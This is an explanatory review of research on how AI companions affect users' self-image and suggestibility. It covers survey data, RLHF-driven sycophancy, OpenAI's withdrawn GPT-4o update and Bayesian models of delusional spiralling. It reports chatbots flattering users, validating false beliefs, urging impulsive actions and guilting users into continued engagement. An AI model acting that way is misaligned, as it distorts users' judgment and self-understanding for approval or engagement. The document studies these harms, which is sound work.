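# How AI companions affect users' self-image and their vulnerability to manipulation

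## What AI companions are and how they could influence a user

An AI companion is a conversational computer system that a person returns to for friendship, advice, comfort or romance. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies in ordinary language. Some companies sell these systems specifically as companions. Replika gives each user a single companion, whose name and looks the user chooses, while Character.AI offers a library of characters, many of them written by other users. General assistants such as ChatGPT can serve the same purpose, and they probably account for most companion use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, found that 83% of the companion users surveyed had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, 64% had used Google's Gemini and 8%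 had used Character.AI. These figures cover use of any kind, but they suggest that research on the dedicated apps alone would miss a large share of companion users.

The worry about AI companions is that talking to one every day might change how people see themselves and make them easier to influence. Either effect could occur without the other.

### How many people use them, and why

Estimates of how many American adults use AI companions range from 4% to 27%, mostly because pollsters define companion use differently. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional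 support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

The Elon figure of 27% of adult internet users covers everyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 people to find 1,000 such users. Two-thirds of them had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. The 20% who used one when lonely make up about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys' results differ less than their headline figures do.

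Younger people report more use of AI as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 US schoolchildren aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed (OPB, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). This category is also broad, and includes a child who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin a grade average.

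About half of the Elon companion users (51%) said that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset, 38% said they sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone, and 39% said they have told it things they would not tell other people. Most of them seem only lightly attached: 36% said they would not miss talking to AI about personal matters at all if they no longer could, 40% would miss it a bit, and 24% would miss it a lot. Any strong effect on self-image or judgment would presumably show up first in that last group, and an average over all users could easily hide it.

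### What sets a companion apart from a single chat

The most obvious difference is that an AI companion is always available. A user can talk to it at three in the morning or forty evenings in a row, so the effects of each conversation can accumulate. Many companions also store details from earlier conversations, and a remark about a user's "usual" shyness can come back weeks later as if it were an established fact. Some companions have no such memory, but a user who retells the same story each night provides some of the continuity.

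AI companions also have a persona, a character that stays roughly the same between conversations. Users often shape it themselves. In the Elon survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. Users who do this then hear opinions about themselves from a character they partly created.

Most companions are warm as well. Some claim to have feelings, share details about "themselves" or say they are invested in the user. Researchers call this relationship-seeking behaviour and have measured a trend towards it in newer models. People readily respond to such cues. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited a simple program with understanding and empathy. They argue that fluent modern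 systems intensify the effect, and that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it.

Finally, a companion has no competing needs. A friend gets tired, takes offence, or wants to talk about their own bad day, and these interruptions help a person see how they come across. One Elon respondent wrote, as praise, that "AI doesn't have an ego." Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) add in *Alignment Without Understanding* that flattery between people often has an audience, such as in a meeting or at a party, and that bystanders may ridicule it. Only the user sees a chatbot's flattery, and they propose that it works as a "private mirror" that mainly affects the user's self-concept. The paper is theoretical, so this is a hypothesis, though a testable one. The company that runs the chatbot, however, has a commercial interest in continued use. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said that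 their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whether or not the user deserves it. Du and colleagues distinguish agreement about facts, about judgments and about feelings. Social sycophancy is the kind that concerns the user personally. For example, a chatbot might assure a user who has just shouted at a colleague that they were only setting a healthy boundary.

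Much of a chatbot's tendency to agree with users comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in building a chatbot, people compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly. If these people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

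Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the adjustment makes matters worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot would agree with it with probability *p* before this stage of training. When training pushes only lightly towards reward, the change in that probability is approximately

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

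where β stands for the strength of the push. The reward gap, which comes from the raters, fixes the direction. The middle term governs how far the chatbot moves, and it is largest when the chatbot is undecided: it equals 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at *p* = 0.02. The same bias in the raters thus moves a wavering chatbot more than ten times as far as a confident one. Under heavier training the averages no longer settle the question, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest. In their computational experiments Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and that these gaps shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

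The theorem holds for any measurable feature of a reply, so it covers praise of a user's character as well as agreement about facts. This drift can probably go further on personal matters than on factual ones, because a chatbot that has heard one side of a quarrel has much weaker evidence about whether a user was right to stop speaking to his sister than about whether Paris is the capital of France.

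In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that together they had weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because trial users liked it. A test that measures user approval will tend to pass a model that has learned to win approval, so it is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

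OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. A year after that update, 35% of the Elon companion users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

### Self-concept, persuasion and manipulation

Self-concept, or self-image, means a person's beliefs about their own traits, abilities and worth. For example, a woman might believe that she is hopeless with money. If months of encouraging conversation lead her to think that she has a gift for investing, her self-concept has changed, whether or not she invests well. Such changes may be for the better or for the worse, but they don't include passing moods. In the Elon survey, 73% of companion users said that they often or sometimes feel confident after talking to AI, and 14% that they feel insecure. These feelings may be temporary,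 so they are not necessarily changes in self-concept.

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices through any communication, including honest argument. A friend persuades you if she gets you to take the earlier train by pointing out that the later one is always full. Manipulation works by bypassing or exploiting judgment. If a friend sighs that everyone always leaves her just as you reach for your coat, you may well stay longer, though she has given you no reason to. A chatbot can send a similar message when a user says goodbye.

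Whether manipulation requires intent is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, classes influence and manipulation as malicious use and treats risks to human autonomy separately, as systemic risks. AI companions fall partly under both. Training a chatbot on users' approval or continued use might lead it to make them feel guilty for logging off, even if nobody at the company intended this. For the user's sake, it makes more sense to define manipulation by how the influence works than by what anyone intended.

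### Who is vulnerable, and when

Prior vulnerability is a condition that a user already has when they start using the chatbot and that may raise their risk, such as loneliness, youth, grief or a psychotic disorder. Acquired susceptibility is being easier to influence as a result of using the companion. A grieving widower who downloads a companion app has prior vulnerability. He would also have acquired susceptibility if six months of using the app made him accept a bad argument from the chatbot that he would have rejected on the first day.

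Surveys can readily detect differences between people who use companions and people who do not. In the Gallup data, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The JED Foundation found worse mental health, and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, among students who turned to AI in distress. Gallup's researchers and the JED Foundation's research director both say that their data cannot show which came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist quoted by OPB, thinks that preliminary data point both ways, with distressed children seeking out chatbots and the chatbots perhaps adding to the distress. But even if companion use makes some children lonelier or sadder, that alone would not show that it makes them more suggestible. Showing that would require a direct test of influence, either repeated over time or comparing users with similar people who have not used a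 companion.

The route by which it might arise has four links:

1. Repeated framing and feedback from the companion change the user's self-image.
2. Attachment to the companion grows.
3. Outside voices, such as friends, family and professionals, lose weight.
4. The user becomes easier to steer.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail while the others hold. A user may grow attached to a chatbot but still trust a sister's judgment more. We have some reason to expect this to be common. Gallup found that digital friendships in general complemented in-person ones, and in the Elon survey 59% would rather talk with friends and family than with AI, while 11% preferred AI. Only 6% said that their chatbot at times discourages them from talking with other people. The order may also differ, since someone may become attached because they already had few other people to turn to.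 The fourth link is the easiest to accept too soon. A chatbot may well persuade a stranger in ten minutes, so when a companion changes a long-standing user's mind, this is not evidence that the user has become easier to persuade unless the same message works less well on comparable people without that history. If this link does hold, the stakes are considerable, since 67% of the Elon users had consulted AI on health, fitness or lifestyle choices, 41% on major financial questions and 11% on whom or what to vote for.

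Researchers study these links in four main ways. In a randomised experiment, they assign people by chance to a companion or an alternative, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment. This is the best way to establish a cause, but the result applies only to the chatbot, people and duration tested, and it would be unethical to assign someone in a psychotic episode to a chatbot that may worsen it. A survey over time asks the same people the same questions months apart. It can show whether loneliness tends to precede heavy use or follow it, although an event between surveys, such as a divorce, may have caused both. Conversation records show what the user and chatbot wrote, so researchers can count how often the chatbot flatters users or tries to make them feel guilty for leaving, but the records contain little about the rest of the user's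 life. A case report describes one person in detail, as in the published accounts of users who became delusional over long exchanges with a chatbot. It can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to measure and suggest how it came about, but it cannot show how common the harm is, because case reports seldom cover users who were unharmed.

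## What earlier psychology found about social influence, self-image and isolation

Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century studying how people change one another's behaviour, beliefs and self-image. Their findings give some reason to expect an AI companion to influence its user. But most of the experiments involved strangers who met once, and several relied on conditions that a chatbot does not reproduce.

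### The looking-glass self

The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley argued in *Human Nature and the Social Order* (1902) that people's feelings about themselves depend on how they think others see them. A person imagines how they appear to someone else, imagines how that person judges them, and then feels something like pride or shame. Cooley called this the looking-glass self. A boy who sees his aunt wince while he is singing may decide that he can't sing, even if she winced because she remembered a dentist's appointment.

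Later research supports Cooley's emphasis on imagination. Shrauger and Schoeneman (1979), in *Symbolic Interactionist View of Self-Concept*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that people's self-image largely matched how they thought others saw them, but did not consistently match how others really saw them. These are correlations, so the match may arise partly because people assume others see them as they see themselves, as when a man who considers himself dull assumes that his colleagues do too.

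A companion can state an opinion of the user outright, so he has less to imagine about how it judges him. Few colleagues would tell the man that he is perceptive and brave, but a chatbot may do so several times in one evening. On Cooley's account, this praise affects his self-image only if he believes that there is some judgment behind it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, note that an AI may have less influence because people may treat it as a tool, but their experiment still found some alignment between users' self-concepts and a chatbot's personality. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not protect users much. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How Low Can You Go?*, found that people left out of a simple online ball-tossing game felt worse even if they believed that a computer controlled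 the other players.

A companion that remembers earlier conversations can also remind users of what they used to be like. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) sees both benefits and risks in records of a person's past. A mood tracker may remind a depressed person that her low periods usually pass within weeks, while someone with years of gloomy diaries may find it harder to start thinking of himself as content.

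### Expectations and labels

Other people's expectations can change what a person does. Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid (1977), in *Social Perception and Interpersonal Behavior*, had 51 pairs of students, each a man and a woman who had not met, talk by telephone for ten minutes. Each man first saw a photograph, supposedly of his partner, that really showed another woman, either attractive or unattractive. Judges who heard only the women's half of the recordings rated the women as friendlier and more sociable when their partners expected someone attractive, although the women knew nothing about the photographs. The men had spoken more warmly to these women, who apparently responded in kind.

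A change like this could alter someone's self-image only if it outlasted the conversation. In *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) tested whether such changes last, using 108 male students in groups of three. Two men in each group competed to react faster to a signal, and each could distract the other with noise at one of six levels. Before the game, one player read a fake questionnaire that described his opponent either as aggressive and cruel or as a kind man who liked writing poetry. Among players who expected a hostile opponent, 61% chose noise levels that averaged in the upper half of the scale, compared with 28% of those who expected a gentle one. The supposedly hostile opponents, who had not seen the questionnaires, then became more aggressive.

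Each opponent then played the third man, who had no expectations about him. The extra aggression carried over only when the experimenters had encouraged the opponent to see his choice of noise as a sign of the type of person he was, rather than as a reaction to the other player. The result is fragile, because there were only 36 opponents across four conditions, or about nine in each. If it is right, whether behaviour carries over depends heavily on how people explain it to themselves, and a companion can easily supply an explanation. A user who snaps at her chatbot and is told that she has always had a fierce streak may act on that idea in a meeting the next day.

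Labels may also work when someone states them openly. In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (Miller, Brickman and Bolen, 1975), one group of American fifth-graders repeatedly heard that they were neat and tidy, another heard that they should be, and a third heard neither message. The first group improved considerably more. According to Cass (2014), a student's summary of the study, each group was a single class and the messages continued for eight days. At the start, 15% to 20% of the children in each class used the bin. Two weeks after the messages stopped, the class that had heard it was tidy still did better, while the class that had heard it should be tidy did slightly worse than the class that heard neither message.

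The researchers then found that second-graders who were told that they were good at mathematics, or that they worked hard at it, improved more than those who were told that they should be good at it. The final tests took place several weeks after the first, according to a Macmillan textbook figure, *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*. Miller and colleagues suggest that telling a child to be tidy implies that she is messy, while calling her tidy hides the attempt to influence her. A chatbot's praise could have the same advantage, since a user who would resent advice to be more assertive may not notice that "you're someone who stands up for herself" also encourages assertiveness.

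However, a single class per condition is weak evidence, because one class may have had a better teacher or a tidier group of friends. The children also heard the messages at school, from adults with authority over them. Results in adults are mixed. *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (Bryan, Walton and colleagues, 2011) reported that turnout rose when a survey asked people about being "a voter" instead of about voting. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) found no such effect in a larger field experiment, and the two teams disagree about whether the elections were comparable.

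Expectations probably have modest effects outside the laboratory. The review *Interpreting interpersonal behavior* (1986) found ample evidence that people's expectations of others can lead those others to behave as expected. But Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, concluded from decades of classroom research that the effects are typically small and more likely to fade than to build up, with possible exceptions among pupils from stigmatised groups. This is a reason not to assume that a companion's influence accumulates over time. However, pupils get a new teacher every year and share that teacher's attention with a class of thirty, while a companion may keep describing one user in the same way for much longer.

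### Why flattery may not change a poor self-image

The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if their self-image is poor, because a stable self-image makes the world more predictable. The theory suggests why users with a poor self-image might not become confident when a chatbot calls them brilliant.

Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, told 73 people that two graduate students had each written a personality profile of them. Everyone read the same two short summaries, one favourable and one unfavourable, and chose which profile to read in full. Among the depressed participants, 82% chose the unfavourable profile, compared with 64% of those with low self-esteem but no depression and 25% of those with high self-esteem. Giesler and colleagues confirmed the depression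 diagnoses with clinical interviews, which addressed critics' argument that the participants in Swann's earlier studies were only mildly unhappy and that truly depressed people would want praise.

The participants seem to have chosen whichever summary they thought more accurate. Of the people with low self-esteem, 11 found the unfavourable summary more accurate, and all 11 chose it. Another 11 found the favourable one more accurate, and 8 of them chose it. When asked which of their traits they most wanted to hear about, the depressed participants still tended to put their better ones first, though less consistently than the others did. Similarly, Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, had found that people at every level of self-esteem preferred to hear about their strengths, but wanted unfavourable feedback when they asked about their weaknesses.

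In the meta-analysis *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, Kwang and Swann (2010) pooled the results of many studies and concluded that the desire for praise and the desire for confirmation govern different responses. According to Seih and colleagues (2013), praise makes people feel better even when their self-image is poor, but they judge feedback more favourably when it fits that self-image. The confidence that many Elon respondents felt after talking to AI may be an emotional response to praise. Some caution is due because Swann helped to write both the theory and the meta-analysis, which excluded some studies for not meeting the theory's conditions for a fair test.

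For a user with a poor self-image, flattery and agreement may therefore have opposite effects. Suppose he writes that he ruins every friendship. If the chatbot replies that he is a wonderful friend, he may enjoy the compliment without believing it. But he may well believe the chatbot if it agrees that friendship seems harder for him than for most people, and keep returning to it. Agreeing with him is probably more harmful than complimenting him.

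This is more worrying given Kwang and Swann's finding that people seem to stop seeking confirmation of a poor self-image when they might lose the relationship by doing so, and start again when the relationship is secure, as in many marriages. *Work of Psychologist Featured in Washington Post* (University of Texas at Austin, 2007) describes one of Swann's studies of married couples, in which people with low self-esteem felt closer to spouses who rated them negatively. A chatbot will not leave a user for telling it how worthless he is, so on this theory he has little reason to stop seeking confirmation from it.

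The user's state of mind may also affect how they respond to praise. In *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise*, Swann, Hixon and colleagues (1990) found that people with a poor self-image were more drawn to a favourable evaluator when they had to choose in a hurry or while remembering a telephone number. They proposed that praise appeals immediately, while comparing it with one's self-image takes effort. If so, users may find the same compliment more convincing when they are tired late at night.

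### How two speakers' self-images converge

Conversation can change how people see themselves even without praise or labels. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*, Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024) put people in groups of four, had each person talk to the other three in turn, and compared their ratings of their own traits before and after. Partners' self-ratings became more alike, and the more alike they became, the more the partners enjoyed the conversation. The study did not include a comparison group of people who didn't talk, which turned out to be a serious weakness.

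Izuma and Kakinuma (2025), in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, showed that repeating a questionnaire can produce the same pattern. First ratings contain more random error than later ones, and most people rate themselves highly on the same traits. Suppose a woman carelessly rates her kindness 40 out of 100 on Monday, then gives her settled opinion, 70, on Tuesday. Her rating is now closer to almost everyone else's, because nearly all people think they are fairly kind. In two online studies, they told participants not to communicate with anyone, and the participants' ratings still converged. Ratings also converged when people rated how positive the traits were instead of how well the traits described them.

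In *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025) added a comparison group of 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, with no assigned conversation in between. Their ratings also converged, but less than those of the original participants. The difference between the groups was 0.28 standard deviations after the first ten-minute conversation and 0.54 across all the conversations. By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The smaller figure is the better human baseline, because the larger one compares people who had several conversations with people who filled in the questionnaire only twice. Even the smaller figure does not come from a fully randomised comparison, because the researchers recruited the comparison group later.

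After one conversation, participants' self-ratings also shifted towards the group's typical self-view, and did so more than the self-ratings of people who did not talk (d = 0.31). Some of the apparent influence of one partner on the other may therefore be both partners moving towards how most people describe themselves.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a study of how people and chatbots adapt to each other's language, contrasts two explanations for why speakers grow more alike. One is that they want to be liked or to belong, a motive that a chatbot lacks, though its user may have it. The other is that hearing a word or an idea makes it come to mind more readily, an effect a chatbot could produce as well as a person could. Two strangers can each become more like the other, but a chatbot has no lasting self-image to revise, so any lasting change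 would have to be in the user.

We also can't assume that the effect of one conversation grows steadily over many. In *Hyperscanning shows friends explore and strangers converge*, researchers scanned the brains of 60 pairs of people as they talked. Strangers became more alike in brain activity and language as the conversation went on, but friends became less alike and covered more varied topics. The study did not measure self-image, but if a long-standing companion feels more like a friend than a stranger, convergence may slow or even reverse.

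### Repetition and allies

Repetition alone makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), students rated whether plausible but obscure statements were true, three times at two-week intervals. Their ratings rose for statements repeated in every session, both true and false, but not for new ones. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found an average effect size of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, depending on how the studies made the comparison.

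*Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition can make a false statement more believable even to people who know the right answer. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found that this illusory truth effect was much weaker a month after the first exposure than immediately after it. *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) found that the second exposure adds the most and each further one adds less. This suggests that hearing a claim from a companion for the fortieth time should add little to its believability, although regular reminders might keep the effect from fading.

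These experiments mostly used trivia that participants had no strong feelings about. A statement such as "your sister has always resented you" is different, because the user can compare it with years of memories. The user may also have been the first to voice that suspicion, and may mistake the chatbot's repetition of it for a second opinion.

Having even one supporter can make it much easier to disagree with a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant judged which of three lines matched another in length, after several people working for Asch had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that participants went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time. When one other person answered correctly, they did so only about a quarter as often. Conformity also fell sharply even when the dissenter's answer was more wrong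 than the majority's.

The basic result has held up fairly well. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) analysed 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity varied by culture and had declined in the United States since the 1950s. *The Power of Social Influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in Switzerland, with an error rate of 33%.

A companion is more like the ally in these experiments than like the majority, because it is a single voice and usually takes the user's side. This could help a teenager whose classmates all insist that she is ugly, but it could also help a man keep believing that his neighbours are spying on him when his wife, brother and doctor all tell him they are not. Asch's participants could see the right answer, so an ally helped them to be accurate. In a dispute about the neighbours, an ally makes it easier to resist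 other people whether or not they are right. A friend who doubts the chatbot could help the user question it, but Asch did not test disagreement with a single trusted partner.

### Isolation, suggestibility and fraud

In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal studied isolation by paying students to lie on a bed for days in a small room, with goggles that let in only blurred light, cuffs over their hands and a steady hum in the background. In *Cognitive Effects of Perceptual Isolation*, Scott, Bexton and colleagues (1959) described playing students recordings arguing that psychic phenomena, such as ghosts and telepathy, are real. Students who heard the recordings under ordinary conditions became somewhat more inclined to believe this, and the isolated students changed their minds more. In *Attitude Manipulation in Restricted Environments*, Peter Suedfeld (1964) also found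 that attitudes changed more after 24 hours of darkness and silence, particularly among people who tended to think in simple categories.

These experiments are better evidence of cause than surveys of lonely people, but the samples were small and the setting itself may have influenced the results. Orne and Scheibe (1964), in *The Contribution of Nondeprivation Factors in the Production of Sensory Deprivation Effects*, put people in an ordinary room for four hours without sensory deprivation. Those who had first signed an alarming release form and seen a "panic button" reported more of the symptoms associated with sensory deprivation. Some of the McGill students may likewise have behaved as they thought isolated people should.

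The students' isolation is a weak comparison for the use of AI companions. The students had almost nothing to look at, hear or do, and the recordings were a rare break from boredom. Someone who uses a companion can also watch television, go to work and search the internet for a different opinion. Most users also have other people to talk to. In the Elon survey, far more of them preferred talking with friends and family than with AI.

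Experiments on social exclusion come closer to everyday loneliness. Williams, Cheung and Choi (2000), in *Cyberostracism*, had participants play an online ball-tossing game in which the other players, controlled by a computer, sometimes stopped throwing to them. Participants who were left out were more likely to go along with a group's wrong answers in a later task. Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams (2008), in *Ostracism Increases Social Susceptibility*, found that exclusion also made people more likely to agree to requests. Both studies measured what people did soon after a brief snub. They do not show that months of loneliness have the same effect, or that talking to an AI companion causes loneliness.

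The evidence linking lasting loneliness to fraud is mostly correlational. *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson, 2013) analysed survey data from 4,400 older Americans, 4.5% of whom said they had been victims of fraud in the previous five years. The figure was 14% among those who were most depressed and whose social needs were least fulfilled, and 4.1% among everyone else. The survey measured depression six years before participants reported fraud, so depression could plausibly have come first. But participants answered the questions about social needs and fraud at the same time, so the fraud may have caused some of the unmet social needs. For example, a widow who has lost her savings to a man she met online may withdraw from her friends out of shame.

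Even if the victims were lonely before the fraud, loneliness may not have made them worse at judging what they were told. Lonely people may answer more calls from strangers, or have nobody at home to warn them before they send the money. An AI companion could replace people who would have warned the user, or it could recognise the scam and warn the user itself. Either would change the user's risk of fraud without making them more or less suggestible.

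## Mathematical models of a user and a chatbot that agrees

Experiments on allies and repetition suggest that a companion's agreement can strengthen a belief, but they don't show how much it should. Mathematical models can show what a careful reasoner would conclude from that agreement, and how wrong she can be if she misjudges why the chatbot agreed.

### How agreement adds up

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and when someone agrees with an idea,

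new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the idea is right ÷ chance of agreement if it is wrong)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her manager wants to get rid of her, and mentions this to her companion every evening. She assumes that the companion is twice as likely to agree if she is right, so each agreement doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 9. After five evenings of agreement the odds are 32 to 9, and she is about 78% sure.

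Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption may be wrong. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, she should still be only 10% sure. An honest listener might agree 80% of the time if she were right and 40% if she were wrong. A chatbot that responds like this listener half the time, and automatically agrees the other half, will agree 90% of the time if she is right and 70% if she is wrong. After five agreements from it, she should be only about 28% sure. Even an honest chatbot may know only what she has told it. In that case its later agreements add no evidence to the first, and she should be about 18% sure.

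Now suppose a friend at the same office doubts her suspicion, and his view divides the odds by four. This lowers the probability from 78% to about 47%, cancelling the effect of two of the five agreements. If she stops talking to him, she loses that correction, and a companion that always agrees will not replace it.

### When the chatbot chooses examples that fit

A chatbot can also agree by offering examples that suit the user's idea. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who is considering several explanations for something. She tells the chatbot one of them, and the more likely she thinks an explanation is, the more often she names it. An unbiased chatbot would answer with examples drawn from the world, and enough of these would lead her to the truth. The sycophantic chatbot gives examples of what she would see if her explanation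 were right. She treats them as a fair sample and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in each explanation, taken across many such users, does not change. But individual users grow more certain. If 1,000 users each give an idea a 10% chance, then in the long run about 100 will be nearly sure that it is right and 900 nearly sure that it is wrong, though none of them has learned anything about the world. A study that measured only the average belief would not detect this. The result requires only that users wrongly trust the examples to be a fair sample, and it holds even without wishful thinking.

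To test the idea, the researchers had 557 adults play a guessing game with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot then supplied two more sequences, and participants guessed and rated their confidence again after each. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers rising by two" learns little from 8-10-12, because it fits both rules.

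Among participants who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the chatbot without special instructions. The rate was 8.4% when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each guess and 14.1% when they told it to contradict each guess. Participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and by 9.5 with the confirming one. It fell by 20.6 points with the contradicting chatbot and by 56.8 with random numbers.

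The effects on confidence are clearer than those on discovery. The researchers had not planned the comparison that produced the fivefold gap, and the difference in the planned comparison, between confirming and contradicting guesses, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating. Even if a similar share gave no final guess and all of them would have been wrong, that group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

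In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to offer, and 11.8% found the rule. The ordinary chatbot therefore probably held people back more through its choice of examples than through its praise. But the game took only five minutes and had little at stake, and people may hold on to beliefs about their families or themselves much more firmly.

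### How a careful reasoner can spiral

In a delusional spiral, user and chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user holds it with great confidence, as some users reportedly have after long exchanges. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of how this could happen. The user starts out undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps:

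1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability called π, it chooses or invents whatever best supports what she has just said. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
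4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

A naive user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random, so each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. To become 99% sure of something false, she must hear twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of π and counted how often this happened within 100 rounds.

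An impartial chatbot almost never misled users. A flattering one did so more often even when π was 0.1, and in half of all conversations when it always flattered. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often at every level. The extra harm therefore comes from the loop in which the user's opinion shapes the reply and the reply shapes her next opinion.

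Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer but did not prevent them. When the user voices the false belief, a flattering chatbot gives her a misleading fact 64% of the time, because only one of its two facts has to be misleading. When she voices the true belief, she hears a misleading fact only if both are, which happens 16% of the time. If the chatbot always flatters, it follows that once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the true facts she hears will push her further from the truth. A real chatbot can choose from far more than two facts, so it could more easily find one that supports what the user says.

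### Users who expect flattery

Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates from its replies how often it does. She was much less likely to spiral than an uninformed user at every level of sycophancy (π). Her risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upwards because frequent flattery is easy to detect. Informed users did worse with a flattering chatbot that told only the truth than with one that could also lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

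They compare this to a puzzle from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor must report results honestly but can choose the investigation. If he picks one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent. She does so even though she knows how he chose the investigation.

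Knowing about flattery is still a strong protection. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts undecided and is right about how the evidence reaches her will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. For the informed user, this limit holds on average across the levels of flattery she thinks possible. The title's "ideal Bayesians" therefore face very different risks depending on whether they know the chatbot may flatter them. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model and found that spirals fell from about 45% of conversations for naive users, at a high level of sycophancy, to almost none for informed ones.

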